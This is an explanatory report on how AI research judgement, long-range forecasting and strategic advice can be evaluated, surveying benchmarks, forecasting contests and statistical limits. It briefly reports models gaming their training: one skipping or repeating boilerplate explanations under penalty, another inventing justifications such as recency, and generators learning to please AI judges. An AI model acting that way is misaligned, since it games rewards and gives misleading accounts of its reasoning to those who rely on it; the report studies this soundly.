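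To compare the system with people, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Five researchers judged each of the 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on it, and their majority vote was right on 22 (48.9%). The trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). The best researchers on each topic were right on 27 (60.0%), but Wen and colleagues picked them by their scores on the same pairs, which inflates their result.

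The system did much better than the group vote, but it beat the best individuals by only two pairs. Forty-five pairs are too few to show that it is better than the best experts. Researchers also don't usually judge an idea in their own field by spending nine minutes with a written summary. They would normally read the papers and perhaps run a small test.

Published results have another weakness as test material. Papers usually report that the new method won, so a system could score well by working out which idea was the paper's own. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy didn't depend on the newer idea being the winner, and that the system remained accurate when they added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas. They still couldn't rule out that it relied on some superficial feature. On 33 pairs from unpublished projects, which no model could have read about, it was right on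 21. That result is useful if it holds up, because researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained much smaller models to do the same thing. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, so each question concerned one benchmark instead of a majority over several. They used the same strict scoring as Wen and colleagues. Their best model, which has eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 20% before training and 77.1% after. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without any special training.

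The 77.1% is not quite a forecast, because Mule and colleagues' training and test ideas covered the same years, and many of the results were already public when the base model was trained. They also ran a harder test on 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, using results reported in 2024 or later. Their best model's accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as GPT-5's, and no other model they trained got above 49%. On Wen and colleagues' test questions, the best of these small models reached 67.5%. A good deal of the skill therefore does not transfer to new material, though some does.

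Training a model on outcomes can reward correct predictions without rewarding good reasons for them. Mule and colleagues also trained some models to explain their choices before answering. One learned to skip the explanation, and when the researchers penalised short answers, it repeated the same few sentences. The explanations from another, the version that did best on Wen and colleagues' questions, became superficial. It sometimes claimed that an idea was better because it was more recent, even though the descriptions had no dates. Such explanations would be little help to someone deciding whether to trust a prediction.

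### Suggesting a researcher's next step

Both kinds of test use problems that someone has tidied up in advance. Anthropic tried to measure the same skill using its own researchers' everyday work. It took sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were using Claude on an open-ended problem, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of them, it identified a moment when the researcher took an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's actual next step was better.

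Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human's choice 51% of the time. By April 2026, Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. Anthropic warns that this isn't a like-for-like comparison of human and model judgement, because the company deliberately picked moments when the human's choice could have been better.

The score depends heavily on which moments are tested. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments when the researcher's next step had been a strong one, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose all research moments resemble one set or the other, and a model wins 64% of comparisons when the researcher went astray and 20% when the researcher chose well. If researchers went astray a quarter of the time, the model would win 31% of all comparisons. It would win half only if researchers went astray about two-thirds of the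 time. So the 64% does not show that Mythos Preview usually chooses better next steps than Anthropic's researchers.

Anthropic included the second set to check whether the judge was biased. If the judge had simply preferred suggestions written by Claude, it would have preferred them there too. But the check can't rule out hindsight. The judge had access to the outcome of the human's step, and that information alone would push its verdicts towards Claude in the set where the step had failed and towards the human in the set where it had worked.

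The judge also saw only what followed from the researcher's step, because nobody had carried out the step that the model suggested. Its verdict therefore depended on what would have happened if the researcher had followed the suggestion. When the session ended with a definite answer, such as the setting that caused a crash, the judge could see whether the suggestion pointed towards it, but with a vaguer problem it had to guess.

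The improvement between models, about 17 more wins, is more informative than either percentage because the models faced the same 129 moments. With so few moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. Anthropic could replace some of the judge's guesses with outcomes by letting the model carry out its suggestion from the point where the researcher went wrong. That would be fairly easy for a crash that engineers can reproduce, but much more expensive if the next step was a long training run.

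## Can an AI's choice of research direction be judged before the results are in?

When an engineer is tracking down a crash, a good next step shows results the same day, but a research direction may take years to do so. Problem selection is also hard to score because the value of a direction depends on what other people do. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, became popular in 1986, but neural networks only became the dominant approach to image recognition after 2012, once other people had built large labelled datasets and fast graphics chips. Anyone who scored neural networks as a research direction in 2000 would probably have rated them poorly.

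In TasteVal, people and models worked on the same problems, so their scores were comparable. A laboratory that spends two years on one research direction has no such comparison, because it never learns what it would have found with another. If the direction fails, the idea may have been bad, or the team may have carried it out badly or been unlucky.

To score a choice of research problem before the results are in, researchers need a substitute for those results. They have tried expert opinion, citation counts, the papers that other scientists later published, and the work of one distinguished scholar.

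### Agreement with experts

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as what research would help when a defence does well in tests but new attacks still get through. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

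Working alone, the researchers agreed with one another on 53% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Discussion by itself didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly above chance only where a researcher had revised the scores after discussion and reported strong confidence in them. It reached 68% in those cases, which made up only 65 of 353 comparisons. Baig and colleagues measured this agreement against researchers who had not been part of the same discussion, so it can't simply be the result of colleagues persuading each other.

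Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and limited how often any proposal could appear. On the remaining 92 pairs, other researchers agreed with the preferred choice about 77% of the time. This figure is an estimate that combines scores from different people, because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. In their summary of the paper, they report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

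The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time. All the others were within two standard deviations of chance. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right, much worse than guessing. On those 18 pairs the models put too much weight on how well each proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to, so some of Fable 5's shortfall had little to do with taste. Hiding the question raised the models' scores on those pairs by 17 percentage points. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader asked whether the comparison was fair, since the researchers could revise their scores after talking to a colleague and the models apparently could not.

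A model that scored 77% would predict a confident researcher's preferences about as well as a colleague would. That would be useful, but it would not show that the model can pick projects that turn out well, because nobody carried out the projects. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of earlier scores, one model justified a choice by describing this researcher as a conservative scorer who rarely gave a 4. A model could raise its score by learning this researcher's scoring habits, without learning anything about research.

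Some of the researchers' disagreements came from simple mistakes. Baig and colleagues had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by cause, using summaries of the recorded discussions. In 17% of them one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time or a better-read colleague could fix those. In 23% the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, which only results can settle. In another 21% they weighed importance, novelty and tractability (how feasible the project is) differently, and even results might not settle that.

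Reviewers of finished papers agree with each other more than the researchers in TASTE did when working alone. In the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, reviewers disagreed about 31% less than random decisions would have. By the same measure, the researchers in TASTE disagreed 6% less when they worked alone and 54% less on the final 92 pairs. Much of the rise from 6% to 54% came from discarding the choices that people found difficult, which are probably the ones where good taste is most valuable.

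### Citations

Citations record what researchers used, and there are enough of them to train on. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published before 2025. Each pair came from the same field and period, but one paper had significantly more citations. They trained models to predict which one from the titles and abstracts. As in Wen and colleagues' test, the model had to be right with the papers in both orders. Training raised the accuracy of one 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 test pairs. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training.

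The 30-billion-parameter model improved from 71.7% to 83.1% on pairs of papers published in 2025, after the training period. It also improved when both papers in a pair came from the same professor, so it is less likely to have been just recognising the work of famous groups.

People can therefore check a model's citation predictions against outcomes, at least over a year or two. But predicting citations is different from recognising important research, because papers also collect citations when their topic is fashionable or they provide a dataset that many people need. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers receive few citations at first and become highly influential later. Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on inheritance in peas is a famous example, since biologists largely ignored it until 1900. A model trained on citations from the 1870s would have ranked it below work that botanists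 have since forgotten. *TastyBench*, a small earlier test, ranked 38 papers by how quickly they gathered citations, which favours early recognition even more strongly.

Expert opinion and citations can also disagree, as the accepted NeurIPS papers showed. Tong and colleagues' citation-trained model picked the paper with the better review score in 88.5% of pairs from another leading conference. But those pairs came from all submissions, so the model may have had the easier task of telling weak papers from strong ones.

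Tong and colleagues then used a trained citation predictor as the reward for a second model, which proposes follow-up ideas to existing papers. After this training, three other AI models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version in 81.5% of cases. Nobody tried the ideas out. When Tong and colleagues used an ordinary model as the reward instead, the win rate was still 73%, so most of the gain did not depend on the citations. Much of what the second model learned may therefore have been how to write ideas that AI judges like.

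### What researchers did next

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely AI research proposals matched the papers that researchers in the same areas later published. The study gave six language models a library of papers, ending in 2025, from four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (AI systems that learn to predict how an environment changes) and automated research. The models wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with papers published between January and August 2026.

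For citations, Zhong and colleagues compared each paper's reference list with that of the most similar proposal, and each proposal's list with that of the most similar paper. For ideas, a language model summarised each document under five headings, including the problem, the proposed approach and the research plan. Another model then checked how many of a human paper's headings matched those of a similar proposal, giving more weight to rarer matches. They also scored the 2026 papers against one another to set a human baseline. The AI proposals reached about 26% of that baseline on citations and 18% on ideas.

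The human level is low. On ideas, the 2026 papers scored between 10.5% and 13.9% against one another, depending on the area. In machine learning systems, 28% of the papers shared a problem with another 2026 paper, but only 4% shared an approach. Researchers mostly propose different things from one another, so a model at 100% of the human level would make proposals about as typical of its field as an ordinary paper.

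A typical proposal wasn't necessarily a good one. Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers rate 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas, but its proposals received an average overall rating of 22.5 out of 100, the lowest of any model, compared with 49.5 for the human papers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had some of the lowest matching scores for ideas, yet the reviewers rated its proposals above the human papers for soundness, presentation and contribution. They rated its proposals below the human papers for feasibility and expected success.

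A proposal that matches no human paper could still be a good idea that nobody has had yet. Zhong and colleagues tested this by including unmatched documents in the blind review. They concluded that the unmatched AI proposals were weaker ideas, not overlooked opportunities, because they scored 46.6 for expected success, compared with 54.2 for the matched ones. That may well be true on average, but the overall ratings were almost the same, at 37.9 for the unmatched proposals and 39.2 for the matched ones. The reviewers also guessed that the AI proposals were AI-written 86% of the time, which may have lowered their scores. Averages also reveal little about whether a few of the unmatched proposals were excellent.

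The 2026 authors could read other 2026 papers while they worked, but the models weren't allowed to, which may explain part of the gap.

### One scholar's published work

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, the political scientists Hall and Myers (2026) introduce SnyderBench, a test that compares AI models with one leading researcher, Jim Snyder. They showed 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models summaries of 22 Snyder papers as examples of good taste, and asked each model to write 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics. PhD candidates in American politics and AI models then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without being told the source. For each pair, they chose the study whose design would answer its question more convincingly, and the one that would teach people more about an important question if nobody knew the answers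 yet.

The graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but they preferred the designs of almost all the models released from January 2026 onwards. The newer models had learned to look for natural experiments, in which some accident or change of rules separates otherwise similar groups of people. Snyder wrote many of his papers decades ago, so some of the models' advantage may come from methods that spread through the field later. Even when the graders liked a model's design, they often found its research question much less valuable than Snyder's.

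A grader can assess a research design largely by reading it and looking for other causes that could explain the result. Research questions have no comparable test, and the human graders did not consistently agree on their quality. Hall and Myers suggest that models may still lack a sense of what makes a political question important. They also suggest that question quality may not be a meaningful concept in such a varied field, or that people may value a question partly because a person came up with it.

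Graders can disagree about individual pairs and still lean the same way overall. Suppose each grader independently prefers Snyder's question 70% of the time. Two graders would then agree on 58% of pairs by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and Snyder would still win comfortably. The graders could be favoring better questions, or something unrelated to the question, such as how the text reads.

### A sound proposal that most experts reject

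In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. Most geologists rejected the idea for decades, partly because he could not convincingly explain what could move a continent. They accepted it in the 1960s, after surveys of the sea floor supplied new evidence. Suppose an AI system had picked continental drift as the most promising direction in geology in 1915, and its developers had scored the choice with each of the four substitutes.

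| Substitute | Likely score over the next ten years |
|---|---|
| Expert agreement, as used by Baig and colleagues | Wrong, because most confident geologists would have preferred a rival proposal |
| Citations, as used by Tong and colleagues | Unclear, because critics also cite ideas that they think are mistaken |
| Later papers, as used by Zhong and colleagues | Little credit, because few geologists were pursuing the idea |
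| A leading scholar's work, as used by Hall and Myers | A probable loss on the importance of the question, if the graders shared the profession's view |

Experts are right about most of the ideas they reject, so scoring an AI by its agreement with them would usually be fair. But such a score can't distinguish exceptional judgement from bad judgement. Suppose most experts reject 100 proposals, of which five are sound. One system backs ten of the 100, including all five sound ones, and another backs ten at random. Both systems disagree with the experts ten times, so they get the same score, even though the second probably found none of the sound proposals.

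Judging proposals by expert agreement doesn't penalise every original idea. In TASTE, the researchers tended to prefer proposals that AI models rated as more novel (correlations between 0.36 and 0.51 for five leading models) and less tractable. Experts can therefore reward novelty when they can see its value. But a model that was better than its field would often disagree with the experts about ideas whose value they couldn't see.

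### When AI reviews win every comparison

Evaluators can also compare reviews of research instead of the research itself. Times Higher Education reported on a 2026 study, not yet peer reviewed, by Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard. They run rapidPeer, which pays academics to review drafts before journal submission. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus write an equivalent for each of 134 human reviews of 124 papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, acting as judge, preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former editors of leading journals read ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. King said they had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing.

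The editors' verdict matters more than GPT-5.5's because AI judges may favour AI writing, even from another company's model. But it covers only ten pairs. If each editor judged all ten, 87% is 26 judgements out of 30. The judges also compared the reviews without seeing the papers, so they could tell which review looked more thorough but could not check whether its criticisms were correct.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes an attempt at a firmer standard, a benchmark that plants errors in real papers so that people know in advance what a good reviewer should find. Three AI models still judge whether each review caught each error, but that is a much narrower question than which review is better, and they all agreed in 91.6% of cases. AI reviewers also appear to be good at catching errors. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that authors and committee members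 at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, rated AI reviews above human ones for this.

The same work on finance and accounting also compares AI reviews with whether one of three leading finance journals published the paper within two years. That is closer to an outcome, but editors and reviewers still decide what is published, so a high score would again show agreement with experts. Neither method tests whether a reviewer can recognise a paper that will matter in twenty years.

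King and Worthington's result therefore supports the claim that AI can write reviews that experienced editors prefer, but gives much less support to the claim that AI is better than people at deciding which research is important. King himself asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be "deciding what's good science", and the study warns that AI reviews could push research towards conventional ideas. If that happened, it would also make some substitute measures less reliable. Once AI reviewers help decide which papers journals publish, publication and citation records will partly reflect AI preferences, and a model could score well by agreeing with other models.

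### Carrying out the proposals

In December 2025, Baig and colleagues submitted two proposals to the selection round for the Anthropic Fellows Program, which funds four-month safety projects, without telling the reviewers that an AI had written them. One came last and the other 37th out of 74. Nobody noticed that they were AI-written, which Baig and colleagues attribute partly to the limits of quick human review and partly to the models' ability to write good proposals.

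A programme like this could go further and test choices against outcomes. An AI could choose half of the projects and experts the other half, with researchers assigned to them at random and the results compared a year or two later. If 10% of the experts' choices and 20% of the AI's turned out to be important, the programme would need about 200 projects of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. That is a lot of projects, but a large funder could manage it.

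Once the results were in, somebody would still have to decide which ones were important, but they would have much more evidence than a proposal provides. Results can also change how experts rate an idea. Zhong and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts at first rated AI-written ideas above human ones, but the advantage shrank after people carried out the ideas.

The method works for small, short projects. Directions that take ten years or need a very large training run would allow too few trials.

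## How can a long-range forecaster be tested before events resolve?

A forecast is easier to check than a research proposal, because nobody has to decide whether it was important. Anyone can compare the forecast with the true answer once the question resolves, but for a long-range forecast that can take years. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 blog post, describes a trial of an AI forecaster built by the start-up FutureSearch. After five minutes of research, the forecaster gave a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. Even in 2040 the answer may be unclear, because the US doesn't routinely measure how many people catch colds.

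The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score from the rain example, where lower is better. If an event's true chance is q and a forecaster says p, the score to expect is:

expected Brier score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The q(1 − q) term comes from luck, which no forecaster can remove. The (p − q)² term is the penalty for misjudging the odds, and it is zero only when the forecaster states the true chance. Forecasters therefore do best on average by reporting what they believe.

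### How many questions it takes

Suppose a set of events each has a true chance of 50%. A forecaster who says 50% expects a score of 0.25, and one who says 60% expects 0.26. The gap is only 0.01, but on any single question the 60% forecaster does 0.09 better if the event happens and 0.11 worse if it doesn't. Luck therefore moves the comparison by about ten times the real difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 780 independent questions:

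(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 ÷ 0.01)² ≈ 780

Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection. If the worse forecaster were wrong by 5 percentage points instead of 10, the evaluator would need about 3,100 questions.

An evaluator probably needs more questions to tell an excellent forecaster from a mediocre one when the events are distant. If even the best possible forecaster can do little better than the historical average on questions about 2036, the two will give similar probabilities.

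Ten-year questions are also few, and their answers are correlated because one war or recession can change hundreds of them. If the score gap between two forecasters on one question had a correlation of 0.05 with the gap on any other, a thousand questions would provide about as much evidence about who is better as 20 independent ones. Adding more questions would never provide the equivalent of more than 20.

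According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance that year of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics. Some experts reply that AI abilities tend to rise together, so the misses may all come from one mistake. By the same reasoning, a forecaster's long run of successes on related questions may come from one good guess.

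Correlation between questions can also put the wrong forecaster at the top of a leaderboard. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system forecasting American politics in September 2024 could have improved its chance of an outstanding score by treating the presidential election as already decided. Suppose two parties are equally likely to win an election, and each of many questions has an 80% chance of a yes if one party wins and 20% if the other does. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and scores 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler who says 80% every time scores about 0.16 if the party it bet on wins and 0.52 if that party loses, an average of 0.34. The gambler is the worse forecaster but has an even chance of beating the honest one, and in a large field some gambler will probably finish near the top. The paper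 recommends testing forecasters over several separate periods, but with ten-year questions each period would last ten years.

An average Brier score also barely reflects skill at predicting rare events, which matter a great deal in long-range planning. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin flips scores about 0.125. A forecaster who does somewhat better than chance on the coin flips but has no insight into the rare events scores about 0.1, which ranks higher because lower Brier scores are better.

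### How good AI forecasters are on short questions

By late 2026 the best AI forecasters were roughly as accurate as the best people on questions that resolve within weeks or months. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Software generates its dataset questions from statistics such as share prices, and its market questions come from platforms where people forecast or bet on events. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reports that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters.

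For the top system, built by Cassi AI, the p-value for the gap with superforecasters was 0.41, meaning two equally accurate forecasters would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time. For Google DeepMind's system it was 0.14. Both results are consistent with the systems being as accurate as superforecasters, but they don't prove it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, says the results fit parity better than superiority.

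A system can enter ForecastBench's preliminary ranking once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually about ten days after it submits forecasts, and the main leaderboard after 50 days. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the resolved questions are skewed towards the shortest horizons. The questions are also unevenly spread across subjects. In the version that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 of 6,402 came from a single database of armed conflict.

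The human side of the comparison is out of date because the Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, an earlier update, reports that the first group of superforecasters and the latest models had no questions in common, so the institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute accepts that its own extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn of 2026.

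On market questions, a system can score well by copying the market price. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, Dominus (2026) examined 527 ForecastBench entrants. Among those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 scored worse than the price they had received, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The Cassi system and the median superforecaster came closest, so a tie between them is weak evidence that either knows more than the market.

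In September 2026, for the first time, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. AIs also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions, such as how much Brent crude oil would cost, resolved within about four months. Jeffrey Liang estimates that building the winning bot took him less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. But the human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such wins to exhibition results.

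Metaculus, the platform behind the cup, also runs a stricter comparison called FutureEval, which hides the forecasts of ten professionals from the bots. In spring 2026 it gave bots 297 questions that resolved between January and May, and gave 99 of them to the professionals as well. A team of the ten best bots scored 1.25 points per question below the professional team, with a 95% interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had been about 20 points below. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap narrowed further to 0.26 points, which is far too small to distinguish from zero. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

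### From months to years

Nobody knows whether AI skill at forecasting months ahead carries over to forecasting years ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI start-up Mantic, thinks people still have an edge at longer range, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test.

Evidence about human forecasters is also thin. According to Hindustan Times, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters predicting 300 days ahead could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well as ordinary forecasters predicting 60 days ahead. So forecasting skill can extend most of a year ahead, though accuracy falls with distance.

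Results over about three years are less encouraging for superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts made in 2022 by 169 people, including superforecasters and domain experts. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters' short-range records therefore didn't give them a clear advantage, though so few questions could have revealed only a large one.

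The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied still longer periods by scoring forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997, some reaching 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. People therefore seem able to make skilled long-range forecasts, at least on some slow-moving subjects.

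An evaluator could measure how an AI's advantage over a simple baseline, such as the historical average, changes between forecasts made one month, six months and two years ahead, and then extrapolate to ten years. That would be better evidence than a score on four-month forecasts. But it assumes that the trend continues smoothly, and a new technology or a major war could break it.

### Testing on past events

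Developers can avoid the wait by asking an AI about events that have already happened, while limiting it to what people knew at the time. This is called backtesting. It can produce thousands of scored forecasts in a day, but information about the answer often leaks into the test.

Sometimes the choice of question reveals the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A tester in 2025 might include the question because her death in 2022 had settled it. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so a system that knew it was being tested in 2025 could infer that the answer was no. They found that at least 3.8% of one published set of questions, and at least 10% of another, revealed their answers because they had resolved early. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could already have been confirmed.

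Date-restricted searches also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020, they got pages about American politics, although the date became strongly associated with politics only after the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Some pages had the wrong date, and others probably ranked highly because the search engine's ranking reflected later events.

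Training data can also leak answers, sometimes even about events after a model's stated cutoff (the date when its training data supposedly ends). GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. They caution that the model could have guessed, because news reports had discussed the visit in October. It is safer to use only events after the model's release.

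Even a partial leak can distort a score badly. Suppose an honest forecaster gives an event a 40% chance and it happens, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a partly remembered news story moves the forecast halfway to the right answer, to 70%, the score improves to 0.09. That is three-quarters of the improvement the forecaster would get from knowing the outcome. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) derives this result for any forecast that a leak pulls towards the truth.

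Zhang and Stadie also show that a common test for leaks doesn't work. Auditors often compare a model's accuracy before and after its cutoff, and suspect a leak if it did better before. But a model has the most information about the period just before its cutoff, so even without a leak, its forecasts get worse as events move further away. They scored five leading models on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, which the models can't have memorised. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, a pattern that auditors would read as a leak.

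Zhang and Stadie propose two better tests for leaked answers. One looks for a sudden drop in accuracy exactly at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge fades gradually but memorised answers stop there. The other compares the model with an older one that can't have seen the answers. When they applied these tests to leading models, they found one sign of a leak. They found no significant leak at the cutoffs they tested in five models that the usual check would have flagged as suspicious. So careful backtests can be informative, at least over short periods.

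Backtests are much harder to run over ten years. To backtest a forecast from 2015 about 2025, a developer needs a model that knows nothing about events after 2015. Such a model would have learned from less text, and its score would be a poor guide to a current system's ability. Zhang and Stadie similarly argue that a clean model trained for comparison would be too outdated to stand in for the one under test. There are also few separate decades to test, and each has its own dominant events.

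### Catching contradictions

A long-range forecaster can be tested by checking whether its forecasts are consistent with each other. These checks don't require any outcome, so they work as easily on questions about 2040 as on questions about next week. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that says Argentina has a 50% chance of winning the World Cup. To be consistent, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the check can't show which.

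Suppose an AI gives these three answers:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A: the US lands a person on the Moon between 2030 and 2035 | 50% |
| B: China lands a person on the Moon between 2030 and 2035 | 40% |
| A or B: at least one of them does | 95% |

Suppose an AI gives event A a 50% chance, event B a 40% chance, and "A or B" a 95% chance. These can't all be right, because the chance that at least one event happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, which is 90%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) measures such contradictions by the risk-free profit a trader could make from them. If the AI's probabilities are prices for bets that pay $1 when the event happens, a trader can buy the bets on A and B for 50 and 40 cents and sell a bet on "A or B" for 95 cents, which leaves 5 cents. If neither event happens, no bet pays and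 the trader keeps the 5 cents. If only one happens, the trader receives $1 and pays out $1, so the profit is still 5 cents. If both happen, the trader receives $2 and pays out $1, for a profit of $1.05.

The contradiction proves little about how wrong the AI is. The AI could remove it by lowering "A or B" to 90%, and all three numbers might still be far from the truth. The 5-point excess guarantees only that at least one of the three is off by at least 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7 points.

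Consistency could still be a useful proxy for accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using questions with known answers. More consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores, with correlations above 0.9 for some consistency checks. But these models varied widely in general ability, and a more capable model is likely to be better at both logic and forecasting. The correlation may be much weaker between two excellent forecasters, which is the comparison that a claim of superhuman ability requires.

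Consistency also stopped working as a proxy for accuracy when Paleka and colleagues tried to improve it directly. They built a system that adjusted a forecaster's answers to remove contradictions. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks the system targeted, but not on others, and they were no more accurate. Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, so researchers should eventually be able to see whether consistency predicts accuracy several years ahead.

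### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed it in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions that will resolve very late or never. Evaluators divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and reward each person for predicting another group's typical forecast. If the forecasters can't communicate, the best way to predict what a careful group will conclude is often to work out the answer carefully. In an experiment on questions that did resolve, forecasters rewarded this way were about as accurate as those rewarded for matching the outcomes.

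Reciprocal scoring, like grading by agreement with experts, penalises a forecaster who knows better than the group. Suppose an AI correctly believes that an event has a 30% chance and knows that the human forecasters will say 10%. Its best answer under the Brier score is 30%. Reciprocal scoring rewards only matching the group, so its best answer there is 10%, which hides the knowledge that made it superhuman.

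Replacing the human group with other AI systems would not solve this. Systems trained on mostly the same text may predict one another very well because they make the same errors.

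## Can strategic advice be judged from how things turned out?

A forecast question usually has the same answer whatever the forecasters say, so evaluators can compare hundreds of forecasters on one event. Strategic advice is harder to test because acting on it changes what happens.

Suppose an AI system gives the board of a furniture retailer a ten-year plan to close half the shops and sell online. The board follows it, and profits double. This is only weak evidence that the advice was good, because the board has a single result to learn from, and luck, such as a housing boom or a rival's bankruptcy, affects that result. The board also can't see what profits would have been if the shops had stayed open. Looking at rivals that kept their shops helps a little, but those companies differ in other ways too. A government that follows an AI's advice in a trade dispute also has only one result to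 learn from.

### How much one success proves

Suppose an average adviser's plans succeed 50% of the time and a good adviser's succeed 60% of the time. The board doesn't know which kind of adviser the AI is, so it starts with a 50% chance that the AI is good. If the plan succeeds, that chance rises to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%. If the plan fails, it drops to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%.

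Looking at more decisions makes an adviser only slightly easier to judge, because even a good adviser's plans often fail. A good adviser would typically succeed in six out of ten decisions, and that record raises the chance that the adviser is good to only about 55%.

If the board knew that average advice succeeds exactly half the time, it would need about 190 comparable, independent decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At one decision a year, that would take about 190 years. In practice nobody knows the base rate, so evaluators would have to measure it too. They would need nearly 390 decisions that followed the AI's advice and as many that didn't.

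| Success rate with good advice (50% without) | Chance the adviser is good after one success | Decisions needed if the 50% is known | Decisions needed in each group if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 52% | about 780 | about 1,560 |
| 60% | 55% | about 190 | nearly 390 |
| 75% | 60% | about 30 | about 60 |
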